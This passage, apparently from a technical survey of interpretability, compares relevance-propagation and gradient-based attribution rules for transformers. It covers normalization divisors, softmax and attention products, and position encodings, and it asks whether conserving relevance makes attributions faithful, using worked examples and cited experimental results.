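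A better argument for the rule is that its scores have a clear meaning. On RMSNorm, an entry's score is exactly how much the output would fall if the entry were deleted and the divisor stayed the same. Whether that is the right quantity depends on how much the divisor matters.

### What a frozen scale leaves out

In a real model, deleting an entry changes the divisor. Deleting the 3 removes its contribution of 0.849, but it also lowers the divisor from 3.536 to 2.828, which raises the other entry's contribution from 1.131 to 1.414. The output therefore drops by only 0.566. Deleting the 4 causes the same drop. Neither gradient times input nor the frozen-scale rule assigns 0.566 to either entry.

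An entry can also matter only through the divisor. Add a third entry of 5 to the vector, and keep the sum of the first two normalized entries as the output, which is now 1.715:

| Method | Score of the 3 | Score of the 4 | Score of the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | 0.735 | 0.980 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.426 | 0.431 | −0.857 |
| Drop in output when the entry is deleted | 0.633 | 0.824 | −0.710 |

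Deleting the 5 would raise the output by 0.710, because the 5 enlarges the vector and normalization then shrinks the other entries. The frozen-scale rule gives the 5 zero relevance. Gradient times input gives it −0.857, which is fairly close to the true value of −0.710.

Language models contain neurons, known as entropy neurons, that affect the output by changing the LayerNorm divisor. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that increasing the activation of one such neuron in the final MLP layer greatly enlarged the divisor, which made the predicted probabilities more even but left the ranking of the tokens largely unchanged.

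*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports that entropy neurons write almost entirely in directions that the final matrix barely converts into logits. The study measured each neuron's influence by replacing its activation with its average and recording the change in GPT-2 Small's loss, once with the layer normalization divisor free to change and once with it frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, the effect with a frozen divisor was only a small fraction of the total. The study also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

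Dividing all the logits by the same number makes a model less confident but doesn't change which token it prefers. A user can therefore often ignore the final divisor when asking why the model preferred one token to another, but not when asking why it was so confident. In earlier layers, rescaling can also change the prediction, because it changes the inputs to attention and the MLPs.

### How large is the effect in language models?

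Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a formula for the effect at the final normalization. If replacing a component's output changes the divisor from $S$ to $S'$, and the component's direct contribution to the logit changes by $\Delta c$, measured with the old divisor, then the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta c$$

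The frozen-scale rule corresponds to $S'=S$. This is often a good approximation for a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. Removing a component a tenth as long as the whole vector shortens the vector by only 0.5% if the component is perpendicular to the rest of the vector, but by 10% if it points in the same direction as the rest.

Rushing and Nanda found that the outputs of attention heads often point partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. They tested a late head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct answer. Replacing its output with one from unrelated text reduced the layer normalization divisor on 91% of these tokens, and setting its output to zero reduced the divisor on all of them. Across several models, they estimate that the change in the divisor offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution, but they consider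 this figure rough because the effect varied a lot between tokens.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared two estimates of each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small. One estimate kept the final layer normalization's divisor frozen, and the other recomputed it after removing the head's output. Over 1,000 sequences, the two estimates differed on average by 49% of the typical effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

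The researchers also trained versions of GPT-2 with fixed constants in place of the divisors, which makes the two estimates agree exactly. In the GPT-2 Medium version, removing the context-dependent part of the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss, which is further evidence that these neurons work through the divisor.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models that answered yes-or-no questions. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and split the change in the final result into a direct part and a part due to the final RMSNorm's divisor. The divisor's part was 6.0% to 16.2% as large as the direct part. It opposed the direct part in about half of cases, so freezing the divisor would add error without consistently overstating or understating the importance of sentences.

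These two results probably differ partly because the studies measured different outputs. In Rushing and Nanda's formula, the term due to rescaling is proportional to the logit. Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of a single token, which can be large for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Chlenski and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of two answers, which cancels anything common to both. Explaining a difference between logits may therefore reduce the error from freezing.

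Freezing the divisors can also make an analysis cleaner. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search for backup heads, which become more important when other heads are removed. With the divisors frozen, the known backup heads kept 81% of their increase in importance, while the average change for other heads became negative. The area under the curve for separating the two groups, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

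The divisor seems to matter most when a few entries are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that set four large entries to zero at the input of every full-attention layer. A 340-million-parameter model then took two benchmarks, with the divisors either recomputed or frozen:

| Benchmark | Unmodified model | Entries deleted, divisor recomputed | Entries deleted, divisor frozen |
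|---|---|---|---|
| SWDE | 30.47% | 2.34% | 29.69% |
| FDA | 38.28% | 2.34% | 7.03% |

On SWDE, nearly all the damage came from the change in the divisor, so the frozen-scale rule would probably give these entries little relevance even though the model fails without them. On FDA, most of the damage remained with the divisor frozen, and in a larger model freezing it lowered the average score from 28.91% to 22.27%. The error from freezing therefore depends on the model and task as well as the component.

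At the final normalization, one can check for this error with little computation by subtracting a component's output, recomputing the divisor and comparing the new logit with the old one. In earlier layers, the change in the divisor affects everything that follows, so an exact check requires rerunning the rest of the model.

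## Rules for attention: products, softmax and position

A transformer computes both attention weights and normalization divisors from the input and uses them to scale other values. CP-LRP treats both as constants when it propagates relevance, while AttnLRP treats only the divisors as constants and propagates relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

### Why gradient times input produces a surplus

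In this example, a head attends to three tokens, with attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 3, 1 and −1. The softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the head outputs $o=2.150$, which is the quantity to explain.

Write $z_j$ for the score of token $j$, which is the scaled dot product of the query and that token's key. Raising $z_j$ moves weight toward token $j$ and away from the others, so the derivative of the output with respect to it is $a_j(v_j-o)$. Multiplying by the scores and adding up gives

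$$\sum_j z_j\,a_j\,(v_j-o)=\text{Cov}(z,v)$$

where the covariance treats the attention weights as probabilities. Each score is a product of the query and a key, so gradient times input credits this amount to the keys and then credits it again to the query. The values receive $o$, and the total is $o+2\,\text{Cov}(z,v)$. In the example the covariance is 0.849, so the scores sum to 3.848, which is 79% more than the output.

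Ali and colleagues prove the general version as their Proposition 3.1. For a head with output vectors $o_i$, in the notation used here,

$$\sum_{\text{inputs}}R=\sum_i R(o_i)+2\sum_i\text{Cov}_i(z_i,v)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}$$

They assume that the scores and token vectors average to zero, mainly, they say, to keep the equation simple. The assumption is unnecessary because the two extra terms in their general formula both equal the covariance whatever the averages are.

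The surplus is positive if the head attends most to tokens that raise the logit, and negative if it attends most to those that lower it. It is zero if all the scores or all the values are equal. Ali and colleagues expect the scores and values to covary somewhat, since the model computes both from the same token vectors. Some heads will therefore count too much in the explanation and others too little.

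### Freezing the attention weights

CP-LRP removes both extra terms by treating the attention weights as constants. The head then becomes a linear layer with weights $a_{ij}$, and the usual rule applies to each entry of the value vectors:

$$R(v_j)=\sum_i\frac{a_{ij}\,v_j}{\sum_{j'}a_{ij'}\,v_{j'}}\,R(o_i)$$

In the example, the three values receive 1.996, 0.245 and −0.090, which sum to the output.

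CP-LRP assigns no relevance to the query and keys. Suppose a passage gives the heights of two mountains, and a question names one of them. The name may determine which height a head copies, but CP-LRP assigns all of that head's relevance to the height. The name can receive relevance only through other paths. Achtibat and colleagues add that freezing the attention weights makes it impossible to study the neurons inside the query and key layers.

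Both approaches remain in use. *Playing the network backward* lists DAVE, a 2026 method for vision transformers, among the methods that hold the attention weights fixed and send relevance only through the values.

### Why the epsilon rule doubles relevance at a product

Sending relevance to the attention weights as well requires a rule for matrix products. Entry $p$ of a head's output for token $i$ is $o_{ip}=\sum_j a_{ij}v_{jp}$. An obvious approach is to apply the epsilon rule twice, first with the values held constant and then with the weights held constant.

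With the values constant and the stabilizer set to zero, the weights receive

$$R(a_{ij})=\sum_p\frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip})$$

Adding this up over $j$ turns the numerator into $o_{ip}$, which cancels the denominator. The weights therefore receive all the relevance that arrived. With the weights constant, the values receive

$$R(v_{jp})=\sum_i\frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip})$$

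and the same cancellation gives them all the relevance too. The two sides together receive exactly twice what arrived. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, had already shown that matrix products do not conserve relevance in general under a rule of this kind, and Achtibat and colleagues extended the proof to cover the stabilizer.

AttnLRP restores the total relevance by using $2\,o_{ip}$ instead of $o_{ip}$ in both denominators. This is equivalent to dividing the relevance among the terms $a_{ij}v_{jp}$ with the epsilon rule, then splitting each term's relevance equally between its two factors with the half rule. AttnLRP treats the product of queries and keys the same way.

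In the example, each weight and its matching value now receive the same relevance: 0.998 for the first token, 0.122 for the second and −0.045 for the third. The weights' relevance sums to 1.075, half of the output.

### The softmax rule

The softmax has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial z_j}=\begin{cases}a_j(1-a_j)&\text{if }k=j\\-a_j\,a_k&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Achtibat and colleagues linearize it at the actual input, which is equivalent to using gradient times input as a propagation rule. Score $j$ then receives

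$$R(z_j)=z_j\sum_k\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{R(a_k)}{a_k}=z_j\Big[(1-a_j)\,R(a_j)-a_j\sum_{k\ne j}R(a_k)\Big]$$

Moving the term $-a_jR(a_j)$ into the sum gives the AttnLRP rule:

$$R(z_j)=z_j\Big[R(a_j)-a_j\sum_kR(a_k)\Big]$$

The bracket is the relevance of a token's attention weight minus the relevance it would have if the total were divided among the weights in proportion to their size. It is positive if the token contributed more to the output than its attention weight alone would suggest.

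For the three tokens, the brackets are 0.283, −0.141 and −0.142. Multiplying by the scores of 2, 1 and 0 gives relevances of 0.565, −0.141 and 0, which sum to 0.424. The softmax received 1.075, so it keeps 0.651. The query and keys then split the 0.424 equally:

| Method | Values | Query | Keys | Kept at the softmax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.150 | 0.849 | 0.849 | – | 3.848 |
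| CP-LRP | 2.150 | 0 | 0 | – | 2.150 |
| AttnLRP | 1.075 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.651 | 2.150 |

In AttnLRP, relevance adds up to the right total only if we include the relevance that the softmax absorbs, which Achtibat and colleagues attribute to the softmax's hidden bias of $1/N$.

The hidden bias justifies leaving the softmax some relevance, but not necessarily as much as the rule leaves there. If all three scores were zero, each weight would be 1/3 and the head would output 1, so by this argument the softmax's share would be half of that, 0.5. The rule leaves it 0.651 because, as Achtibat and colleagues note, the remainder also contains the error of the linear approximation. With scores of 20, 0 and 0, the first weight is nearly 1 and the derivatives are nearly 0, so the softmax keeps almost all the relevance it receives. Achtibat and colleagues consider this tolerable inside attention, because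 the values still receive their half. They warn that it is a problem when explaining the final probabilities, and suggest raising the softmax's temperature there.

### Adding a constant to the scores

Adding the same number to every attention score leaves the weights and the head's output unchanged, just as adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the scores receive different relevance (figures rounded):

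| Constant added | First score | Second score | Third score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.565 | −0.141 | 0 | 0.424 |
| 10 | 3.391 | −1.548 | −1.418 | 0.424 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.284 | 0.424 |

The brackets sum to zero, so a constant cannot change the total, but it can make any single share arbitrarily large or reverse its sign. In the last row, the score of the token that receives two thirds of the attention gets no relevance.

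The effect on token attributions depends on where the constant comes from. GPT-2 and BERT add a bias to every key, which shifts all of a query's scores equally. The bias absorbs the resulting changes, so the relevance passed to the tokens stays the same. But if a component shared by every token's vector raises all the scores, the changes reach the individual tokens.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows a related problem at the output of image classifiers. Adding the same amount to every class score stopped Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, from locating a soccer ball correctly in its heatmap.

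One way around the problem is to attribute attention to components of the model instead of to single scores. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to one attention weight $a_s$, moving all the scores from zero to their actual values in 64 steps. If component $i$ adds $c_{ij}$ to the score of token $j$, its attribution is

$$\int_0^1 a_s(t)\Big(c_{is}-\sum_j c_{ij}\,a_j(t)\Big)dt$$

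where $a_j(t)$ are the attention weights along the way. A component that adds the same amount to every score gets exactly zero. If the components' contributions add up to the scores, their attributions sum to $a_s-1/N$, so the part left over is exactly the $1/N$ that a softmax outputs for all-zero scores. This calculation explains a single attention weight, however, and does not by itself propagate a logit's relevance through the whole model.

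### Objections to linearizing the softmax

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that sending relevance through the softmax introduces two kinds of error. One occurs when all the scores are equal. They argue that the resulting uniform attention is only default behavior, but LRP still spreads relevance over the tokens. AttnLRP's rule largely avoids this error because it gives scores of zero no relevance, and if all the scores equal some other number, their relevances sum to zero.

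Their other, more serious objection is that when the scores are large but similar, the attention looks flat, but removing one token's score can have a large effect that the derivative does not capture. Suppose three scores all equal 10, so each weight is 1/3. Setting one score to zero lowers its weight by about 0.33, to almost zero. Gradient times input predicts a drop of 2.22, which is impossible because a weight can never exceed 1.

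You et al. found that skipping the softmax in BERT, as CP-LRP does, brought the scores closer to the effects of deleting single tokens. Achtibat et al. recommend skipping it in standard vision transformers when speed matters, because they found little difference in faithfulness there.

### Why forcing conservation through the softmax fails

All relevance would pass through the softmax under the identity rule, or if the remainder were split equally among the scores. Achtibat and colleagues report that earlier LRP variants for transformers used both approaches. Both can make the next rule divide relevance by a number close to zero.

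In attention, that division happens at the product of the query and key. Suppose the third token's score is 0.001 instead of 0 because two terms of the dot product, 3 and −2.999, nearly cancel. Its attention weight is still about 0.09, with a relevance of about −0.045. The identity rule passes all of this relevance to the score. The epsilon rule then splits it between the two terms in proportion to their values, giving them about −135 and 135.

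AttnLRP's rule multiplies by the score before the next rule divides by it. The score receives a relevance of only −0.00014, and the two terms receive about −0.43 and 0.43. A score of exactly zero receives no relevance, so there is none to distribute between the two terms.

A transformer has many attention scores near zero, and the large relevances from one layer can grow further in the layers below. When Achtibat and colleagues applied the identity rule to the softmax in LLaMA 2 on the Mount Everest question, it produced relevances of about $\pm10^{15}$, as extreme as those from the equal split. They used AttnLRP's rules everywhere else, so the softmax rule alone caused these extreme values.

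In the same comparison, CP-LRP was stable but assigned a lot of relevance to the start-of-text token and to unrelated words such as "attracts". AttnLRP highlighted the correct number most strongly. AttnLRP's developers chose this single example, so it mainly illustrates how different the heatmaps can look.

### Renormalizing the two inputs

Chefer and colleagues conserve relevance by rescaling it after each operation with two inputs. These operations are matrix products and additions to the residual stream, where terms that nearly cancel can again receive huge shares of relevance.

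Let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the total relevance that the basic rule gives the two inputs, and $R$ the relevance that arrived. Chefer and colleagues rescale the scores so that the inputs' totals become

$$\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,R\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|S_v|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,R$$

They prove that the new totals sum to $R$ and that each lies between zero and $R$. At a matrix product, $S_u$ and $S_v$ both equal $R$, so each factor gets half of $R$, as in AttnLRP.

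At an addition, the rescaling can hide opposing evidence. Suppose the residual stream contributes 3 and a layer's update contributes −1, for a total of 2. Chefer and colleagues' formula assigns them 1.5 and 0.5. This conserves relevance and keeps the numbers small, but it makes the update's share positive even though the update lowered the total, and it reverses the sign of every score within the update.

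Their final heatmap also differs from an ordinary LRP attribution. The method multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by that weight's gradient, keeps the positive part, averages over heads and combines the results across layers.

### Attention scores that compensate for each other

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with the softmax derivative. Suppose a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each, and both have the same value. If one token's score falls, the softmax shifts weight to the other token, and the output stays almost the same. Each score therefore seems unimportant on its own, even though lowering both would change the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

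They compare it to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot at a prisoner. Stopping either soldier alone would not save the prisoner, so a test that stops them one at a time would suggest that neither is responsible.

The derivative has the same weakness. Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the logit with respect to attention weight $a_j$. The derivative with respect to the score is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}=a_j\sum_k a_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

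If every token with a substantial weight has the same $g$, the differences between them are zero. The only terms left involve tokens with tiny weights, so the derivative is close to zero. AttnLRP's softmax rule uses the same derivative, so it is affected too.

Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which does not change the model's forward pass but changes the softmax in the backward pass. It divides the scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the softmax before taking its derivative. This flattens the attention weights, so tokens with different values count for more in the sum.

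For example, take scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The original weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The table compares the formula's predictions, multiplied by the scores, with what happens when one sets the scores to zero:

| | One large score | Both large scores |
|---|---|---|
| Actual drop in the output | 0.009 | 0.324 |
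| Prediction with the original weights | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Prediction with weights at temperature 2 | 0.119 | 0.237 |

The higher temperature estimates the joint effect much better but the effect of a single score much worse. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the question. They assume that a change to the input always affects all the interacting scores, an assumption they call naive and that may not hold for every input or model.

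GIM also freezes the normalization divisor and halves the gradient at products, as AttnLRP does. The researchers justify the halving with an example in which an input of 3 passes through weights of 4 and 5 to give a query of 12 and a key of 15. Setting the input to zero reduces their product from 180 to 0, but the gradient predicts a change of 360. They add that halving is a crude correction for a single component, because that component may affect the query much more than the key.

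GIM scores each token by multiplying the modified gradient by the difference between the token's vector and that of a whitespace token. Like DeepLIFT, it uses a reference input, but it doesn't use DeepLIFT's rules.

### How much does the temperature help?

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair among the most important attention weights and found it in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times depending on the model and dataset. The problem is common, at least by their thresholds.

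GIM was tested on a benchmark for identifying which connections between components a model needs for a task. The main metric measures how much of the model's performance the selected connections retain, averaged over different numbers of connections. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version based on integrated gradients, 0.93 for the ordinary gradient and 0.27 for a random choice. On a metric that ignores whether a connection helps or hurts, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients.

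For token attributions, they measured comprehensiveness, the average drop in the output when the highest-scoring tokens are replaced with whitespace. To two decimal places, GIM did better than AttnLRP on 17 of 30 model-dataset combinations, worse on 9 and the same on 4.

The ablations suggest that the temperature contributed little to these token results. Averaged over five models and six datasets, undoing each change lowered comprehensiveness by the following amounts:

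| Change undone | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Halving the gradient at products | 0.30 |
| Freezing the normalization divisor | 0.12 |
| Raising the softmax temperature | 0.01 |

On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, GIM usually did slightly better without the higher temperature. The temperature helped somewhat more on the opposite test, which removes the least relevant tokens first. Most of the benefit for token attributions came from the two changes that GIM shares with AttnLRP. Edin and colleagues ran the ablation only on token attributions, so the temperature may matter more for finding connections inside the model.

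### Relevance for positions

The attention score between two tokens depends only on their vectors, so a transformer needs a way to represent word order. GPT-2 and BERT use the position vectors mentioned earlier. Llama models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. A third scheme, ALiBi, adjusts each score according to the distance between the two tokens.

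*Revisiting LRP* argues that explanations should include the relevance of positions as well as tokens. Its method treats every input as a token paired with a position and assigns the position a separate score at each layer where the model uses it.

The method applies the epsilon rule where position vectors are added to token vectors. If a token's entry is $e$, its position's entry is $p$ and their sum carries relevance $R$, the position receives $\frac{p}{e+p}R$. In DeiT, a family of vision transformers, positions received 16.75% of the total relevance in the tiny model, 22.39% in the small one and 9.22% in the base one.

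With rotary encoding, a rotated query is the product of a rotation matrix and the original query. The method applies the half rule, so the rotation takes half of the relevance. The position of token $i$ at one layer receives

$$\tfrac12R(\tilde q_i)+\tfrac12R(\tilde k_i)$$

where $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_i$ are the rotated query and key.

But ordinary AttnLRP doesn't lose relevance at this step. For a given position, the rotation is a fixed linear layer without a bias, so the epsilon rule passes all the relevance to the original query. The new rule gives part of that relevance to the position instead. The position's score also depends on how relevant the token's query and key were, so it reflects the token's content as well as its place in the text.

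The rule for ALiBi looks less stable. It first assigns part of the score's relevance to the distance between two tokens, then splits that part between their positions, treating the distance as the sum of $i$ and $-j$. For tokens at positions 100 and 99, the positions receive 100 and −99 times the relevance being split. The experiments used Llama models and DeiT, neither of which uses ALiBi.

*Revisiting LRP* also gives an example that it says shows standard LRP is unfaithful. A single attention layer has query, key and value weights of zero, so each value is a constant bias. In the paper's calculation, the output depends only on the distance between tokens, yet standard LRP gives every token zero relevance. But the calculation omits the softmax, which would make the attention weights sum to 1 and the output equal the bias wherever the tokens were. Zero also seems a reasonable score for tokens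 whose content has no effect.

### Does adding positions improve the attributions?

*Revisiting LRP* used the same kind of test as Ali and colleagues, adding tokens back to an empty text in order of relevance. The table gives the area under the curve for AttnLRP, the position scores alone and the full method:

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, movie reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
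| TinyLlama, movie reviews | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3 8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

The full method did best on every row, though by small margins. The position scores alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP, and slightly better on multiple choice. This may be because they measure which tokens' queries and keys mattered, and so indirectly which tokens the model attended to.

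The results for images were mixed. When the test removed patches from least to most relevant, the full method improved the score for the predicted class by an average of 3.97 points across three sizes of DeiT. When the test removed the most relevant patches first, the method did worse than AttnLRP in half of the cases, by at most 1.2 points. Its heatmaps matched the outlines of objects somewhat better. The average overlap rose from 50.1% to 51.4% on the largest model and from 52.9% to 55.9% on the smallest.

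It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from including positions. Each token's final score sums only the positive relevance of its vector's entries and of its positions at every layer, so the published scores don't add up to the logit, even though *Revisiting LRP* presents conservation as a main reason for the method. In an ablation on LLaMA 2, removing this summation of positive relevance across layers lowered the result from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. A fairer comparison would also discard the negative relevance from AttnLRP's scores.

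## Whether conservation makes an attribution faithful

The method in *Revisiting LRP* ranked tokens slightly better than AttnLRP, even though its scores no longer sum to the logit. This is a problem for the usual argument for LRP, that its scores are trustworthy because they conserve relevance. Judging that argument requires a standard for attributions that doesn't depend on what the scores sum to.

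### What faithfulness is

An attribution is faithful to the extent that its scores match what the model's output depends on. Testing this requires changing something and running the model again, so the definition is incomplete until it specifies the change, or intervention. For example, an attribution can predict the effect of deleting one word but not the effect of deleting ten words or swapping one name for another.

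The simplest intervention is to delete one input at a time. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$, the leave-one-out score is

$$\text{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Exact scores need one run of the model per token, so You and colleagues treat LRP as a possible approximation that takes less compute. Researchers must also choose what counts as deleting a token. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fill in randomly masked tokens, so it learned to handle positions with no information. Most language models have had no such training, and a gap in the text may disrupt their predictions for reasons unrelated to the missing word.

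Three other properties are easy to confuse with faithfulness:

- An attribution is plausible if it looks right to people. Highlighting "terrible" in a negative review is plausible even if the classifier actually relied on the reviewer's name.
- The derivative measures sensitivity to very small changes. Madsen and colleagues warn that attributions often measure this instead of the effect of an intervention that people care about.
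- Conservation is a fact about the sum of the scores. One can verify it without ever changing the input, so it cannot by itself reveal what the output depends on.

Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That seems right unless someone specifies an intervention, in which case one can run the model with it and see which attribution predicted the result better.

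### The argument for conservation

The case for conservation is roughly that the scores should account for the whole output. If a rule loses relevance at one component or counts it twice at another, it gives the components the wrong weights relative to each other. By this argument, rules that conserve relevance should rank inputs better.

Requiring scores to account for the whole output has some merit, because a fixed total gives them a scale. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes a similar argument for completeness.

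But the effects of deleting single inputs generally don't add up to the output. For example, if $f=x_1x_2x_3$ and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. Deleting any one input reduces it to zero, so the leave-one-out scores are 24 each, a total of 72. When inputs are redundant, the total falls short of the output. In the saturated network from the DeepLIFT section, deleting either input alone changed nothing, so both scores were zero. An attribution that perfectly predicted the effect of deleting each input alone would break conservation in both cases. Conservation guarantees a correct prediction only for deleting all the inputs at once, and only if the model then outputs zero.

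Judged by deletion, gradient times input double counts a product only when both factors come from the same token. Suppose a model multiplies a number from one token by a number from another. Deleting either token removes the whole product. Gradient times input credits each token with the whole product, which matches deletion, while the half rule credits each with half. If both numbers come from the same token, gradient times input credits that token with twice the product, while the half rule credits it with the product once, which matches deletion. Both branches of a gated MLP take the same token's vector as input, which may be partly why halving the relevance there improved rankings in MambaLRP's ablation.

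The evidence that conserving relevance makes attributions faithful is mixed. In the same ablation, freezing the gate conserved relevance but did worse than the ordinary derivative. In Ali and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, gradient times input ranked image patches almost as well as CP-LRP.

### A sum leaves the individual scores open

Conservation requires the token scores to sum to the logit, which for a 500-token prompt is one equation with 500 unknowns. Adding 10 to one token's score and subtracting 10 from another's leaves the sum unchanged. Giving the whole logit to one arbitrary token also conserves relevance.

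Requiring conservation at every layer is stricter, but it still allows absurd rules. For example, a rule could pass all the relevance at each operation to the first input listed in the code. This conserves relevance everywhere, but the scores depend on the order of the arguments.

Bach and colleagues acknowledged when they proposed LRP that conservation alone does not determine the scores. Conservation is also one of the four axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value. The other three require that inputs with identical roles get equal scores, that an input with no effect gets zero, and that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. Even with all four axioms, using the Shapley value requires deciding what a missing input means. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that no comparable set of axioms singles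 out the rules of deep Taylor decomposition, the theory that researchers most often cite in support of LRP.

The small GELU network from earlier, with $z=3a-2b$, $a=1$ and $b=2$, shows how far conserving scores can be from deletion effects. With two inputs, the Shapley value of $a$ averages its effect over the two possible orders:

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12\big[f(a,0)-f(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(a,b)-f(0,b)\big]$$

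With a missing input set to zero, the four outputs are:

| Inputs present | $z$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ only | 3 | 2.996 |
| $b$ only | −4 | −0.0001 |
| Both | −1 | −0.159 |

These outputs determine both the leave-one-out scores and the Shapley values:

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.159 | −3.155 | −3.313 |
| Shapley value | 1.42 | −1.58 | −0.159 |
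| Identity rule | 0.476 | −0.635 | −0.159 |
| Gradient times input | −0.250 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Deleting $a$ raises the output by about 0.16, because it moves $z$ from −1, where GELU is about −0.16, to −4, where GELU is almost zero. So in the presence of $b$, $a$ lowers the output, and the identity rule gives it the wrong sign. Deleting $b$ raises the output by about 3.15, five times the magnitude of its identity-rule score. Gradient times input gives $a$ the right sign but $b$ the wrong one. This is a more serious error than the identity rule's, because $b$ affects the output far more than $a$ does.

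The identity rule does match the signs of the Shapley values, which equal RevealCancel's scores and also count the case where $a$ is added first. Someone who wants to know what happens if $a$ is removed from this particular input needs the leave-one-out score. The Shapley value averages the effect of $a$ over different sets of inputs. The identity rule is closer to the Shapley value than to the leave-one-out score, though its scores are less than half as large as the Shapley values.

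### The same function can get different scores

Leave-one-out scores depend only on a model's outputs, so they are implementation-invariant, like integrated gradients. An attribution method that gives different scores to two networks computing the same function cannot match the leave-one-out scores of both.

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You and colleagues prove that AttnLRP's rule for products is not implementation-invariant. Their example is the product of 2, 3 and 4. One network multiplies the first two numbers first, and the other starts with the last two. The half rule splits the relevance of 24 at each multiplication:

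| Method | $x_1=2$ | $x_2=3$ | $x_3=4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule on $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half rule on $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The half rule gives the number multiplied in last twice as much relevance as each of the others, and it doesn't predict the effect of any deletion. Gradient times input violates conservation, but it gives 24 to each input in both networks and so predicts the effect of every deletion exactly.

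The same thing happens in linear attention, a variant without the softmax, where the model can do the matrix products in either order. Suppose the query comes from one token, and the key and value come from another. If the model multiplies the query and key first, the half rule gives half of the relevance to the value and a quarter each to the query and key, so the second token gets three quarters. If it multiplies the key and value first, each token gets half.

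You and colleagues tested this by training linear attention networks to recognize MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The two versions shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Both classified about 85% of digits correctly. The researchers computed leave-one-out scores by setting one pixel at a time to zero, and measured the average correlation between attributions:

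| Method | Between the two versions | With leave-one-out, first version | With leave-one-out, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

AttnLRP's scores differed between the versions, as the proof predicts, and were almost uncorrelated with the effects of deleting single pixels in either version. Integrated gradients was perfectly invariant and did no better, so invariance does not make an attribution faithful either. These leave-one-out correlations need some caution because the researchers first divided each set of scores by its sum, which reverses every sign when the sum is negative.

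A real transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this particular reordering. You and colleagues suggest treating larger blocks of attention as one operation, much as researchers merge a batch normalization layer into the preceding convolution in image models. A rule that split the triple product in one step would give 8 to each input regardless of the order. Users who apply one fixed convention to one model will at least get consistent scores, so their immediate problem is smaller than the proof might suggest, but the convention is then part of the explanation.

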